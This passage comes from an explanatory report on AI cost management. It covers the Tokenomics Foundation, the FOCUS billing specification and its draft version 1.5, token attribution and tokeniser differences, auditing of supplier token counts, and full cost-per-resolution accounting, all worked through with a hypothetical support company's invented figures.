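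The Linux Foundation's record with shared software supports part of Storment's reply. But a definition of value is harder to keep separate from competition than code is, because it can determine which product looks best. Storment also describes an intention rather than a safeguard. The announcements mention no seats reserved for buyers, and only three of the named members are mainly buyers. Giving board votes to practitioners with no vendor ties, as the FinOps Foundation does, would be a stronger protection if the Tokenomics Foundation has adopted that practice or decides to.

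The sellers share some interests with the buyers. Cost-management tools need detailed usage data from suppliers, which buyers also requested most often in the September survey. The two groups are more likely to disagree about complexity, because a standard that requires special software benefits the companies that sell that software. Competition among the tool sellers also makes it hard for any one of them to turn its own method into the standard. PointFive's *AI cost needs a standards body* argues that the industry should write standards before building tools, with every vendor working from a definition that it "did not write alone".

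### The division of labour with FinOps

The FinOps Foundation's members were already involved in this work, and 98% of respondents to its 2026 survey managed AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier. Estrada asked Storment why a separate body was necessary. Storment said that tokenomics and the AI supply chain are broader and deeper than FinOps, and that their technical problems need dedicated investment and their own governing strategy.

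Fuller gave TFiR the example of a company that runs models on its own hardware and has to account for energy, cooling, floor space, and buying and replacing machines. FinOps developed around cloud services, where the provider handles all of that and includes the cost in its price. Speaking to Channel Dive, Kinha argued that existing frameworks assume whoever sets up a computing resource also uses it, whereas AI spending is spread across teams, features, agents and customers.

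The two foundations share events and operational staff within a group the Linux Foundation calls its technology value umbrella. According to the FinOps Foundation's *Join the Technology Value Community*, this group also covers FOCUS and IT asset management, the practice of tracking an organisation's hardware and software.

Their leaders have not always described the boundary between the two fields in the same way. In June the Tokenomics Foundation divided tokenomics into the production, consumption and monetisation of tokens, and equated consumption with "FinOps for AI". That makes FinOps for AI one of the three parts of tokenomics, whereas Fuller argued in August that neither field contains the other. In Fuller's account, FinOps staff explain the bill and check that it comes down, while tokenomics staff choose the model, design the caching, test whether quality holds up as token use falls,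 and help set the price of the finished product.

Fuller illustrates the difference with a rise in the price of AI, but gives no figures. The support company can provide some, again invented. Suppose its supplier doubles its prices to $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Over the same period, engineers cut the tokens used per ticket by a fifth, to 16,000 input and 800 output. The assistant still handles 100,000 tickets a month and resolves the same share of them. The token cost of one ticket, previously $0.075, is then:

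- (16,000 × $6 + 800 × $30) / 1,000,000 = $0.12

The monthly bill rises from $7,500 to $12,000. Because the share of resolved tickets hasn't changed, the cost per resolved ticket rises 60%, even though the tokens per resolved ticket fall 20%.

FinOps staff would correctly report that the assistant was $4,500 over its forecast, and Tokenomics staff would correctly report that it had become more efficient. At the new prices, the old design would have cost $15,000, so the engineers are saving the company $3,000 a month.

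A manager who saw only the first report might hold spending at $7,500. The assistant could then handle 62,500 tickets, and the other 37,500 would go to staff. This would save $4,500 in tokens, but the company would lose money if the assistant could have resolved more than 1,125 of those tickets, because each one costs $4 in staff time. A manager who saw only the second report might praise the engineers and leave nobody responsible for a bill that had risen by 60%. Fuller warns that the efficiency work would then have no budget and no owner.

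The example shows that a company needs both sets of figures, but it is less convincing as an argument for two disciplines. Accountants routinely separate the effects of price and quantity changes, and a FinOps analyst with access to token counts could do the same. The stronger arguments for a separate body are that reducing token use without making the answers worse takes engineering knowledge, and that FinOps staff rarely deal with subjects such as energy and product pricing.

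Fuller told TFiR that success would mean companies could forecast their AI spending as accurately as most FinOps practitioners now forecast cloud spending, to within a few per cent. Fuller wants them to reach that point within a few years. The essay's own division of labour assigns this goal to FinOps. Accurate forecasts would prevent surprises like Uber's, but they would not show whether the spending was worthwhile.

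## Putting token charges into a common billing format

A company has to combine the usage records of all its suppliers before it can forecast its AI spending or explain a bill that exceeded the forecast. Those records differ in format and detail. A model maker and a cloud provider may use different names for the same model, and suppliers don't all meter cached input the same way. Shawn Alpay, the FinOps Foundation's director of data engineering, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that billing data is inconsistent across suppliers and types of technology. Companies have therefore had to write their own conversion rules for each supplier, according to the FinOps Foundation's introduction to FOCUS, the open format meant to replace those rules.

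Consistent records would still not show which team or product caused a charge, so the company has to make most of that connection itself.

### How FOCUS records a charge

A FOCUS file is a table in which each row is one charge, usually for an hour or a day of use, and each column holds one fact about it, such as the quantity used or the amount billed. The specification sets the columns' names and meanings and when a file must include them. Suppliers usually produce the files. According to the FinOps Foundation's *What is FOCUS?*, they can also come from vendors of cost-management tools and from internal teams that charge other departments for using a data centre.

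In another example with invented numbers, the support company's assistant reads a million input tokens, enough for 50 tickets, at $3 per million. The FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS for AI* explains which columns apply. The supplier enters 1,000,000 under Consumed Quantity and "Tokens" under Consumed Unit. If it prices tokens by the million, it enters 1 under Pricing Quantity and $3 under List Unit Price, then multiplies them to get a List Cost of $3. A customer with a negotiated discount would have a lower Contracted Cost. The Service Category is "AI and ML". One code identifies the item on the supplier's price list (the SKU), and another identifies the price that applied.

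None of these columns is specific to AI, so the supplier's own codes and descriptions may be the only place that shows which model was used and whether the tokens were input or output. The company can add up its tokens across suppliers, but it has to interpret each supplier's codes and descriptions to work out how much it spent on each model.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.4

FOCUS began in 2023 as a FinOps Foundation working group and later became a Linux Foundation specification project. It needed the largest cloud providers to take part because they produced the files that customers most wanted to combine. Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle joined the steering committee first. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which CIO Dive called the lone holdout among the largest providers, joined a month before the preview of version 1.0. The committee also included some of the biggest buyers of cloud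 services, which probably made it harder for a provider to stay out.

Version 1.0 of FOCUS came out in June 2024. It let customers merge bills from the largest clouds without writing their own conversion rules for the first time, according to the FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS Specification*. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent have also released data in the format.

Later versions extended FOCUS beyond basic cloud bills:

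- Version 1.1 (November 2024) added more detail about cloud charges.
- Version 1.2 (May 2025) covered software subscriptions and purchases made in credits or tokens.
- Version 1.3 (December 2025) added contract commitments and shared costs. It also separated the company that sells a service from the company whose infrastructure it runs on, which are often different when a customer buys an AI model.
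- Version 1.4 (June 2026) added data for matching usage to invoices.

Suppliers take time to support each new version. When the FinOps Foundation (2025) launched version 1.3, it reported that AWS had announced general support for version 1.2 in December 2025, more than six months after the committee ratified 1.2. Microsoft said at FinOps X in June 2026 that it planned to support version 1.4 that year. If a supplier took as long to support version 1.5 as AWS took to support 1.2, its customers would wait until the middle of 2027.

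According to Alpay, roughly 68% of organisations that spend at least $100 million a year were using or experimenting with FOCUS data by June 2026. A company the size of the support company may be much less likely to have the staff for either.

### What version 1.5 would add

Members had until 1 December 2026 to exclude specific patents from their promise to license any that FOCUS 1.5 requires. The steering committee was due to ratify the version on 3 December. No result had been announced by 5 December, but the schedule allowed for publication later in the month, so this doesn't necessarily mean a delay. The FinOps Foundation's *What's coming in FOCUS 1.5, and what is not* describes the draft as it stood in October.

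The table shows the support company's charge in the current version and in the draft. The example uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its prices, with invented codes and account names.

| Information | FOCUS 1.4 | Draft of FOCUS 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Amount billed | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Item sold | Supplier's code, "SN45-IN-STD" | Supplier's code, "SN45-IN-STD" |
| Model developer | No standard label | Anthropic |
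| Model family and version | No standard label | Claude Sonnet, 4.5 |
| Direction | No standard label | Input |
| Cache use | No standard label | Uncached |
| Identity that made the call | No standard column | support-assistant |
| Key it used | No standard column | key-017 |

The draft records both the identity and the key because companies regularly replace keys for security. The identity stays the same when a key changes, so the company can follow the assistant's spending over time. The key helps the company investigate a particular charge, such as one from a key that should no longer be in use. The column holds an identifier for the key, not the secret string, because anyone with access to the billing data could use that string to make calls.

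Labels for cached tokens would help a company work out why its bill had risen. Suppose the support company rereads 80% of its 2 billion monthly input tokens from a cache, at a tenth of the normal rate. Leaving aside the cost of writing to the cache, it pays $480 for the cached tokens and $1,200 for the rest, for a total of $1,680. An engineer then adds the current time to the top of the assistant's instructions. A cache works only if the text matches exactly from the beginning, as the FinOps Foundation explains, so every token now costs the full rate and the input bill rises to $6,000. With the new labels, the company could see that it was using the same number of tokens but no longer reading any from the cache, whereas the total alone would look like a surge in customers.

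The draft also lets suppliers record prices in their own credits. The earlier rules allowed such units but required every currency to have an international code, which credits don't have. A supplier that bills in credits, as Anthropic does through Amazon's marketplace, could show both the credits used and their cost in dollars. The draft recommends standard names for other units, including images, pages and sessions.

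Today, a FOCUS file shows a price only after someone has paid it. A proposed price catalogue, still in final review in October, would list a supplier's prices separately from usage, so the support company could estimate the cost of a new assistant before running it.

The usefulness of these labels and columns depends on what suppliers report. The labels for models and token types are recommended but not required, so a supplier could leave them out and still comply with version 1.5. The columns for identities and keys are mandatory only for suppliers whose billing systems use them.

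### Charges that version 1.5 would not explain

The FOCUS working group did not act on several requests for more detail about AI prices. Version 1.5 has no separate label for reasoning tokens that the supplier bills for but doesn't return. Suppliers that meter these tokens separately are to label them as output, so the customer would see the cost but have no standard way to tell how much of it came from reasoning.

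The draft also has no standard label for batch processing. Two rows could show the same model and number of tokens, with one costing half as much as the other, and the company would have to look up the supplier's codes to find out why. The draft likewise lacks standard labels for prices that change with the length of the prompt, for the type of input (text, images, sound or video) and for the hourly fee Google charges to keep text in a cache.

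The working group also did not adopt a request to treat reserved capacity, which customers pay for whether or not they use it, as a separate type of commitment. Companies can already record it in the columns for general commitment discounts. All these requests remain open for a later version.

### Tracing charges to teams and products

Until suppliers provide better data, and to some extent afterwards, companies have to attribute charges themselves. The FinOps Foundation's paper on token costs recommends starting with API keys. The company gives each application its own key and records the team, cost centre and person responsible for it. This requires no new software, but engineers have to use the right key consistently. If they test a new feature with the support assistant's key, the company will count the cost of the tests as part of the cost of answering tickets.

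Suppliers also offer their own ways to divide a bill. Amazon Bedrock lets customers attach labels that carry over to the cloud bill. OpenAI issues keys for individual projects and provides cost data through an API, while Anthropic reports usage by workspace. These tools don't combine costs across suppliers, and they offer only the categories the supplier has chosen, but they may be enough for a company that buys everything from one supplier.

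A company that needs more detail can send all its calls through a gateway, software that sits between its applications and the models. The gateway adds the company's labels to every call, such as the user, the feature, the cost centre, and whether the call was a test. If the support assistant both drafts replies and sorts incoming tickets, a gateway can track the two tasks separately even when they share an API key. It can also block calls once an application reaches its budget.

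The extra detail produces far more data. A FOCUS file with daily rows for input and output might describe the support assistant's month in about 60 rows. The gateway would have at least 100,000 records, one or more for each ticket. According to The Next Web, Storment said that tracking cloud costs involves hundreds of millions of rows a month and tracking token costs involves trillions. The support company could store its records easily, but a large bank might have to decide which details to keep.

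Some charges never pass through the gateway, such as those for AI features in other business software and for coding tools whose vendors call the models themselves. Even complete records may not show who benefited from a charge. The FinOps Foundation points out that a shared assistant can act for people who never appear in the billing data. The working group postponed a proposed column that would identify consumers.

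### Why token counts are hard to compare

A common format doesn't make prices per million tokens comparable, because each family of models has its own tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens.

*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) measured how many characters ten tokenisers fitted into a token, using 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters from each of eight kinds of text. For most kinds, the highest and lowest results differed by about 20% to 50%, and for numbers and emoji by 100%. Within a single model, essays averaged about 25% more characters per token than technical papers. The usual rule that a token is three quarters of a word is therefore good enough for a first estimate but not for choosing between suppliers.

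A tokeniser can also change between versions of a model. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that Claude 4.7 and 4.8 encoded English at about 3.1 characters per token, compared with roughly 4.2 to 4.8 for other tokenisers, including that of earlier Claude models. At those rates, the same English text would take 35% to 55% more tokens with Claude 4.7 and 4.8.

A difference that large can cancel out a price cut. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.5. If it split the support company's tickets into 50% more tokens, the company would save nothing by switching. The billing data would correctly show a lower price and more tokens, but a manager could easily conclude that the assistant was handling more work.

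The differences are even larger in other languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared translations of the same sentences and found that GPT-4's tokeniser used 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, while DeepSeek-V3's used 2.81 times as many. For Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, both ratios were below 1.4. In *M-GATE*, the Mistral and NVIDIA tokenisers used about 13 times as many tokens for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, as for English. A support assistant could therefore cost several times as much per ticket in one country as in another, even if customers asked the same questions and the supplier charged the same rates.

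Two customers can also send the same prompt to the same model, receive the same text and pay different prices. A word can sometimes be built from more than one combination of tokens, and the model doesn't always use the same one. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) found that this happened often with both open-weight and proprietary models, particularly in languages other than English.

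FOCUS can't correct for any of this, because it records the tokens that the supplier counted. The draft of version 1.5 includes "Character" among its recommended units. A price per character would be easier to compare, but the supplier would first have to charge by the character. For now, the support company would learn more by running the same few hundred tickets through each model and comparing the total cost.

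### Checking the supplier's count

Chris Reed, senior director of IT finance at Priceline, said the company was already seeing discrepancies between the token usage its vendors reported and its internal data. The Next Web, which relayed the remark, doesn't give the size or cause of the discrepancies.

A gateway's cost record can differ from the supplier's bill for several innocent reasons. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, advises customers in its *Cost discrepancy* guide to compare requests, input, output and cached tokens separately. If any of these differs by more than about 10%, the gateway may have recorded it incorrectly or the supplier may have classified the tokens differently. If the quantities match but the costs don't, the gateway may be using a wrong formula or an outdated price. A buyer that estimates tokens itself will also get a different count from the supplier's. The FinOps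 Foundation warns that such estimates can't predict a bill exactly unless the model maker has published its tokeniser, the method it uses to split text into tokens. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* left out Claude and Gemini because neither has a public tokeniser.

The model used may also differ from the one the customer requested. Vitaly Gordon, chief executive of Faros AI, which sells tools for monitoring software development, told TechCrunch that Anthropic handles some of the work sent to its Opus model with the smaller Sonnet or Haiku, and that this appears in its spending reports. A customer that logged every call as Opus would then have records that differ from Anthropic's, even if both counted the tokens correctly.

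Reasoning tokens are harder to check because the buyer never sees most of them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a response with 2,624 reported reasoning tokens, all billed at the output rate. Suppliers may summarize the reasoning, but nobody can recover the token count from a summary. If the support company's supplier overstated output by 20%, the monthly bill would rise by $300 (on the invented figures), and the company would have no direct way to notice.

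Researchers have studied whether suppliers could overstate token counts and how an auditor might catch them. Most of the tests used simulated cheating, so the results are not evidence that any particular supplier overcharges. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to inflate a bill: adding hidden tokens to a call and, in services that use agents, adding hidden calls.

In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) designed a statistical test in which an independent auditor sends a supplier one query after another. They proved that the test eventually detects any misreporting and is unlikely to flag an honest supplier. They tried it on open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families.

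Other methods target hidden reasoning. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that an auditor check numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens, both to verify the count and to see whether the tokens are relevant to the question. This method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. *Predictive Auditing* instead estimates how long the reasoning should have been. That could expose a large overstatement, but a small one would be difficult to distinguish from unusually long reasoning.

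*Token Inflation* (2026) examined three such audits and concluded that more transparency can't guarantee an accurate count while the supplier controls the evidence.

In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to remove some of that control. They consider an agent whose calls pass through a broker, such as a model router, before reaching the supplier. The broker could bill for an expensive model while using a cheaper one, or charge twice for one call and leave out another. In the second case, every receipt would be genuine, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem.

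In the TokenProv system, the customer first signs an authorisation that sets limits on models, calls and spending. Each time a call passes from one company to the next, both sign a record of it. An auditor then matches every call that the supplier accepted with exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. The supplier can also prove that its token count matches the work its model did, either by running the model on secure hardware or by producing a cryptographic proof later if an auditor asks for one.

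In tests on five models, the version with signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request and handled between 94% and 107% of the usual volume. The auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to signed receipts. However, a signature alone commits a supplier to its count without proving that the count is correct. Stronger guarantees require suppliers to change how they run their models or to generate proofs, so buyers can't add these guarantees themselves.

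## Counting the full cost of an AI service

Even an accurate token count covers only part of what an AI service costs, as the Linux Foundation acknowledged when it launched the Tokenomics Foundation. Two items on the roadmap address this. One is the reference model for the total cost of AI, and the other is the planned standard for cost to serve, which would divide that total by the number of calls rather than tokens.

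The reference model planned at the launch had nine components: tokens, computing, storage, data, networking, AI features inside other software, engineering staff, model training and "shadow AI" (tools that staff use without approval).

### What the total includes

Surrounding infrastructure is the least familiar of these costs. Suppose a customer writes to the support company about a refund. Software converts the message into a list of numbers called an embedding, then searches a vector database, which stores the help articles in the same form, for the ones closest in meaning. A program called a reranker sorts the results by relevance. An orchestration program sends the best articles to the model with the customer's message, and monitoring software records what happened. According to the FinOps Foundation, none of these costs appear on the model provider's invoice, and most don't pass through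 a gateway either. A company therefore has to take them from its cloud and software bills and match them to the token bill with a shared label for each application.

Hardware and energy are separate costs only for a company that runs models on its own or rented machines. A company that buys tokens pays for the supplier's hardware and electricity through the price, so adding them separately would count them twice. The price also covers the supplier's profit. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans cites widespread reports that suppliers keep 40% to 50% of what they charge for running models, after the cost of the servers but before the cost of training the next model. At that margin, serving the support company's $7,500 worth of tokens would cost the supplier $3,750 to $4,500. Evans points out that nobody outside these companies knows how long they expect the servers to last, and a shorter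 life would mean a lower margin.

Licences include the help-desk software and any AI subscriptions that charge per user. Staff costs cover the engineers who build and maintain the assistant, and the support staff who update its help articles and check its answers. The support staff's salaries are easy to miss because they are usually in the support department's budget, not the technology budget. Storment lists cloud bills, software renewals, professional services and capital spending among the places where AI costs appear.

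The support company's monthly costs, again with invented numbers, are:

| Cost | Per month | Per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $7,500 | $0.075 |
| Surrounding infrastructure | $7,500 | $0.075 |
| Staff and licences | $15,000 | $0.15 |
| Total | $30,000 | $0.30 |

The total depends on accounting choices. If the company spent $120,000 building the assistant and spreads that cost over four years, it makes up $2,500 of the monthly $15,000. Spreading it over one year would make it $10,000 a month and raise the total to $37,500. The company also has to decide how to divide the cost of a database that several applications share. Two companies with identical assistants could therefore report quite different costs, which is the main reason to want a standard.

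### The seven layers behind a token

The Tokenomics Foundation's *Seven-Layer Tokenomics Stack* describes where costs arise in producing and using tokens. From the bottom up, the layers are energy, hardware, infrastructure, the inference stack, model management and selection, AI access and control, and demand and entry points.

**Energy.** *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that 326 terawatt-hours of electricity would support about 6.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> tokens, or roughly half a kilowatt-hour per million tokens. The support assistant uses 2.1 billion tokens a month, which would take about 1,050 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $105, or 1.4% of the token bill. The estimate is an average, and a large model may need much more electricity, but even ten times as much would come to only 14% of the bill. Storment writes that the cost of running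 a model, traced upstream, is the cost of its electricity. That looks overstated as a description of the price. Storment also argues, more convincingly, that the supply of electricity limits how many chips a company can run at the largest data centres.

Newer chips produce far more tokens from the same power. Nvidia reports a roughly million-fold improvement per megawatt between its 2012 and 2026 generations, though Storment, who repeats the figure, does not vouch for it. A service that loses money on one generation of chips may make money on the next with no change to the model.

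The **infrastructure** layer covers the data centre and the systems that connect and cool the chips. Older air-cooled data centres draw at least 1.5 units of power for every unit that reaches the computers, while modern liquid-cooled ones draw about 1.1.

The inference stack is the software that runs the model. It determines how many requests the chips process together, how precisely they store the model's parameters, and how much earlier work they can reuse from a cache. Two operators with the same chips and model can have very different costs per token, so Storment treats cost per token as a property of the whole configuration rather than of the model.

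**Model management and selection.** A company decides here which models to offer and which one suits each job.

**AI access and control.** Gateways and routers belong to this layer, along with budgets and permissions.

**Demand and entry points** is where a person or another program starts a request. It also includes the design of the assistant's instructions and the amount of text the assistant sends with each ticket.

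A company that buys tokens directly from a model maker can act on the top four layers, though on the inference stack it can do little more than manage caching and prompt length. The supplier runs the bottom three layers and includes their cost in its price. A company that hosts its own models is responsible for all seven.

Pinterest uses a similar model. Ambud Sharma, its principal engineer for efficiency, presented it in *Tokenomics Layer Cake* at FinOps X. According to Kartaca's *The Rise of Tokenomics*, the model has five layers, from chips to routing and governance. The Tokenomics Foundation's version adds energy below these and demand above them. Including demand is useful because avoiding an unnecessary request saves its entire cost. Neither model has a layer for staff, so a company that used the layers as a list of costs would omit staff, which is probably the support company's largest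 cost.

### How much of the cost is tokens

Estimates of tokens' share of spending differ mainly because they use different totals. The FinOps Foundation's working group on token costs found that surrounding infrastructure often makes up 40% to 60% of the combined spending on tokens and infrastructure for a single feature, which would leave 40% to 60% for tokens. This range applies to systems that retrieve documents or use agents. Tokens would make up a larger share of spending on a simple chatbot with no database.

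IBM's Apptio division, which sells software for managing technology costs, puts tokens at about 25% of AI spending. The figure comes from the description of Apptio's October webinar *The State of Tokenomics* (2026), with Storment and IBM's Bill Lobig. Apptio doesn't define AI spending in the description or explain how it arrived at the number. AI spending might mean the cost of one service or a company's entire AI budget, including hardware and training.

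Both estimates can be right. In the support company's case, tokens make up 50% of the combined cost of tokens and infrastructure, but 25% once staff and licences are included. The example uses numbers that fit both estimates, so it isn't evidence for either.

The people making these claims also have a stake in them. Apptio's software tracks costs outside the token bill, so customers need it more when those costs are larger. FinOps staff already manage the cloud bills that cover most of the surrounding infrastructure. Model makers, who didn't produce any of these estimates, would also benefit if customers came to see token prices as a minor expense.

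The share of the cost that goes to tokens also depends on how a company buys AI. If the support company moved its assistant to its own servers, its token bill would fall to zero, even though the assistant processed as much text as before. If it bought the assistant as part of a help-desk subscription, the whole cost would appear under licences. A company can learn little about where it could save from an industry average that mixes these arrangements.

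Its own breakdown is more useful. Halving the support company's token bill would save $3,750 a month, or 12.5% of the full cost. That may be well worth doing, but a manager who looked only at the supplier's invoice would expect the full cost to fall by half.

### From cost per call to cost per resolution

The Linux Foundation wants cost to serve stated per call so that it corresponds to the work performed. This works for the support company as long as each ticket takes one call, in which case the cost to serve is $0.30.

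Agents make cost per call a less reliable measure. According to *What Is Tokenomics* (Gil, 2026), a single prompt can set off 20 model calls. If engineers rebuilt the assistant so that each ticket took four calls at a full cost of $0.10 each, instead of one at $0.30, the cost per call would fall by two thirds but the cost per ticket would rise to $0.40. A standard would need to specify whether a call means one request to a model or one request from a customer. The second definition is better for comparing designs because splitting up the work doesn't change the number of customer requests.

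Neither definition accounts for failures. For processes with several steps, the FinOps Foundation recommends measuring the cost per successful outcome. This is the full cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of attempts that met the required standard.

The support assistant handles 100,000 tickets a month and closes 60,000 of them. Customers later reopen 6,000, which leaves 54,000 lasting resolutions. The same $30,000 then gives three different unit costs:

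- Per ticket handled: $30,000 / 100,000 = $0.30
- Per ticket closed: $30,000 / 60,000 = $0.50
- Per lasting resolution: $30,000 / 54,000 = $0.56

The last figure is more than seven times the $0.075 the company pays for tokens on each ticket. It is still far below the $4 it costs to have staff handle a ticket, but staff also have to handle the 46,000 tickets that the assistant didn't resolve, which affects the return.

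Cost per successful outcome can also reveal a false saving. Suppose the company spends $3,000 less a month on checking the assistant's answers, and the number of reopened tickets doubles to 12,000. Total cost falls by 10% and the cost per ticket handled drops to $0.27. But the number of lasting resolutions falls to 48,000, and at $0.56 each they are no cheaper than before. Staff also have 6,000 more tickets to handle.

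An average cost is the wrong figure for some decisions. Much of the $15,000 for staff and licences would stay the same if more customers wrote in. If the number of tickets doubled, and only the cost of tokens and infrastructure doubled with it, the cost per ticket would fall to about $0.23 without any improvement in the assistant. The company should use the extra cost, $0.15 a ticket or less, to decide whether to send the assistant another 1,000 tickets, and the full cost to decide whether to keep it at all. Storment similarly says that token prices give the cost of one more use but omit the fixed costs that determine whether a project is viable.

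### Idle capacity and the break-even point

Companies that reserve capacity or run their own hardware pay directly for idle machines, unlike those that pay by the token. The Tokenomics Foundation's *State of Tokenomics, September 2026* (2026) found that 31% of 472 respondents ran AI on rented hardware and 29% on private hardware.

For these companies, the cost of a token depends on how busy the machines are:

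cost per million tokens = monthly cost / (monthly capacity in millions of tokens × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of that capacity the company uses. For owned hardware, the monthly cost has to include more than electricity. The *Token Economics Calculator* from Tensordyne, an AI hardware company, uses the purchase price, the number of years over which to spread it, the cost of capital, power consumption and data centre rent.

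Suppose the support company could rent a server for $15,000 a month that can process 7 billion tokens (the numbers are invented, and assume that an open-weight model answers tickets as well as the current one):

| Utilisation | Tokens per month | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 billion | $2.14 |
| 60% | 4.2 billion | $3.57 |
| 30% | 2.1 billion | $7.14 |
| 5% | 350 million | $42.86 |

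The company now pays an average of $3.57 per million tokens, counting input and output together. The server would match that price at 60% utilisation. But the assistant uses only 2.1 billion tokens a month, or 30% of the server's capacity, so the company would pay $15,000 for work that now costs $7,500. The company would need 200,000 tickets a month to break even, and more to cover the engineers who maintain the server.

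A small company can't rent exactly the server capacity it needs, because capacity comes in large steps. Deloitte's simulation of hosting costs, for example, added graphics processors eight at a time. The FinOps Foundation says that reserved capacity at a model provider breaks even with paying as you go at 50% to 80% utilization in most cases. For some of the most capable models, reserved capacity costs more per token even when fully used, and companies that choose it are paying for speed and reliability.

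Uneven demand makes high utilisation difficult. If the support company's busiest hour brings three times as many tickets as the average hour, capacity large enough for that hour will be a third used on average over the month. Some suppliers offer spillover, which sends excess requests to a pay-as-you-go service. The company can then reserve enough for an average hour and pay the normal price for the rest. The FinOps Foundation advises measuring use for 60 to 90 days before committing to reserved capacity.

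Processing many requests together brings a machine closer to full capacity and produces more tokens per hour, but it can also make each customer wait longer. Storment uses the term "goodput" for output that arrives fast enough to meet a stated target. A server has less usable capacity when it runs a support chat, which has to respond within seconds, than when it summarises documents overnight. A company that put the server's maximum output into the formula would underestimate the cost of the chat.

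Cast AI claims that companies use only 5% of their graphics processor capacity, far below the break-even point of 50% to 80%. If that were true of the server above, about $41 of the $42.86 per million tokens would pay for idle time. Gil's conclusion that idle hardware makes up most of a token's cost would then follow.

The 5% figure is much less certain. In the statement, Gil attributes it to Cast AI's research but doesn't describe the companies, define utilisation or explain how Cast AI measured it. The definition matters because a processor can be in use all day but spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Its utilisation would be high if measured by hours in use but low if measured by calculations performed. An average would also be lower if it included machines that engineers keep for experiments. In June, Gil wrote that some Cast AI customers spend six to seven times as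 much on running models on graphics processors as on cloud services. Those customers are unlikely to be typical. Gil also sits on the Tokenomics Foundation's board, so Cast AI has a say in the direction of work on the same costs its software reduces.

Still, Gil's explanations for idle hardware are plausible. Companies reserve machines in case they need them, and machines sit idle when a job finishes early. A company can measure its own utilization by dividing the number of tokens it processed last month by the number its machines could have processed at an acceptable speed.

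### Whether the token is the right unit

The foundation's name may seem odd if tokens are only a quarter of the cost and don't measure results. One objection is that a token isn't a standard quantity. Kartaca contrasts it with a barrel of oil, which has the same volume everywhere. Suppliers divide text into tokens differently, and Storment adds that a token delivered at 5 tokens a second is a different product from one delivered at 500, even if the text is identical.

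Another objection is that counting tokens encourages people to use more of them. Constellation Research's *Linux Foundation launches effort to quantify AI returns* describes tokenmaxxing as a vanity metric with little connection to business outcomes. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who studies language models, discussed a related worry in TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026). Potts calls it "tokenflation", the possibility that token use is growing faster than the measurable value it produces. If that is happening, token counts could rise while returns fall.

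Fuller doesn't address either objection, but argues that people who equate tokenomics with counting tokens mistake a measurement for the subject itself. Fuller says people make most of the decisions that determine the number of tokens before anyone counts them.

If tokens are only a measure of usage, the complaint that they are a vanity metric is much weaker, because the fault lies with managers who reward staff for high usage. The complaint that tokens aren't a standard quantity still holds, because comparing suppliers requires a common unit, and tokens measure usage well within one model but poorly across models.

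The Linux Foundation makes a stronger claim than Fuller's, describing tokens as a consistent unit of usage that drives the various costs of AI and covers all of them. But the support company has costs that tokens don't drive. The vector database costs more when the company adds help articles, and checking takes longer when there are more answers. If engineers halved the tokens in each ticket, most of the other $22,500 would stay the same. The FinOps Foundation's position is easier to defend. It considers tokens a sensible place to start, because they are the unit on the bill and the most portable one across suppliers, but says businesses measure value in outcomes.

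Gil accepts that tokens are a meter but argues that the industry is standardising "the meter in the middle" while ignoring what tokens cost to produce and what their use achieves. That fairly described the standards available in August, although the roadmap already included work on both.

Tokens could also matter less if buyers no longer paid for them directly. A help-desk vendor might charge the support company $0.60 for each ticket it resolved for good. The company would then have no reason to count tokens and could compare that price with the $0.56 that its own assistant costs. The vendor would still pay for every token, including those spent on tickets it failed to resolve, so it would need to know its own cost per resolution before it could safely offer that price.

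## Classifying workloads and choosing cheaper models

A company that knows what a resolved ticket costs can look for ways to reduce that cost. It can redesign its software to use fewer tokens per request, or send some requests to a cheaper model. The Tokenomics Foundation's roadmap includes the Big-T Framework, which the Linux Foundation presents as a step to take before routing. A company uses the framework to classify the complexity of a workload's token costs, then decides which models should handle the workload.

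### The Big-T framework

The idea appears to come from Adobe. In *Big‑T Notation*, a conference talk from April, Neff and Scott (2026) adapted Big O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how a program's running time grows with its input. If the time grows with the square of the input, for example, doubling the input quadruples the time. Big-T applies the same approach to tokens and breaks consumption down into the number of requests, the number of models each request calls, and the agent depth, meaning how many layers of agents call other agents. The Tokenomics Foundation's version has the same name and, as the FinOps Foundation describes it, covers model calls per request and agent depth, so it probably grew out of this talk.

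Neff and Scott name constant, sublinear and unbounded classes, and say that agents start calling other agents at the higher levels. They call Big-T a "thinking tool" rather than a formal system. The support company could have a workload of each kind (the numbers are invented):

- **Constant.** Engineers have a model write an ordinary program that looks up orders and tells customers where their parcels are. Writing it takes 2 million tokens, whether 1,000 customers ask or 100,000. The assistant uses that many on 95 tickets.
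- **Sublinear.** The assistant stores its answers and reuses them when another customer asks the same thing in different words, which engineers call semantic caching. If it can reuse an answer for 20% of the first 10,000 tickets but for 50% of 100,000, ten times as many tickets take only 6.25 times as many tokens.
- **Agents calling agents.** The assistant passes each ticket to four specialist agents, so a ticket takes five calls instead of one.
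- **Unbounded.** An agent keeps searching until it finds an answer, and nothing stops it if there isn't one.

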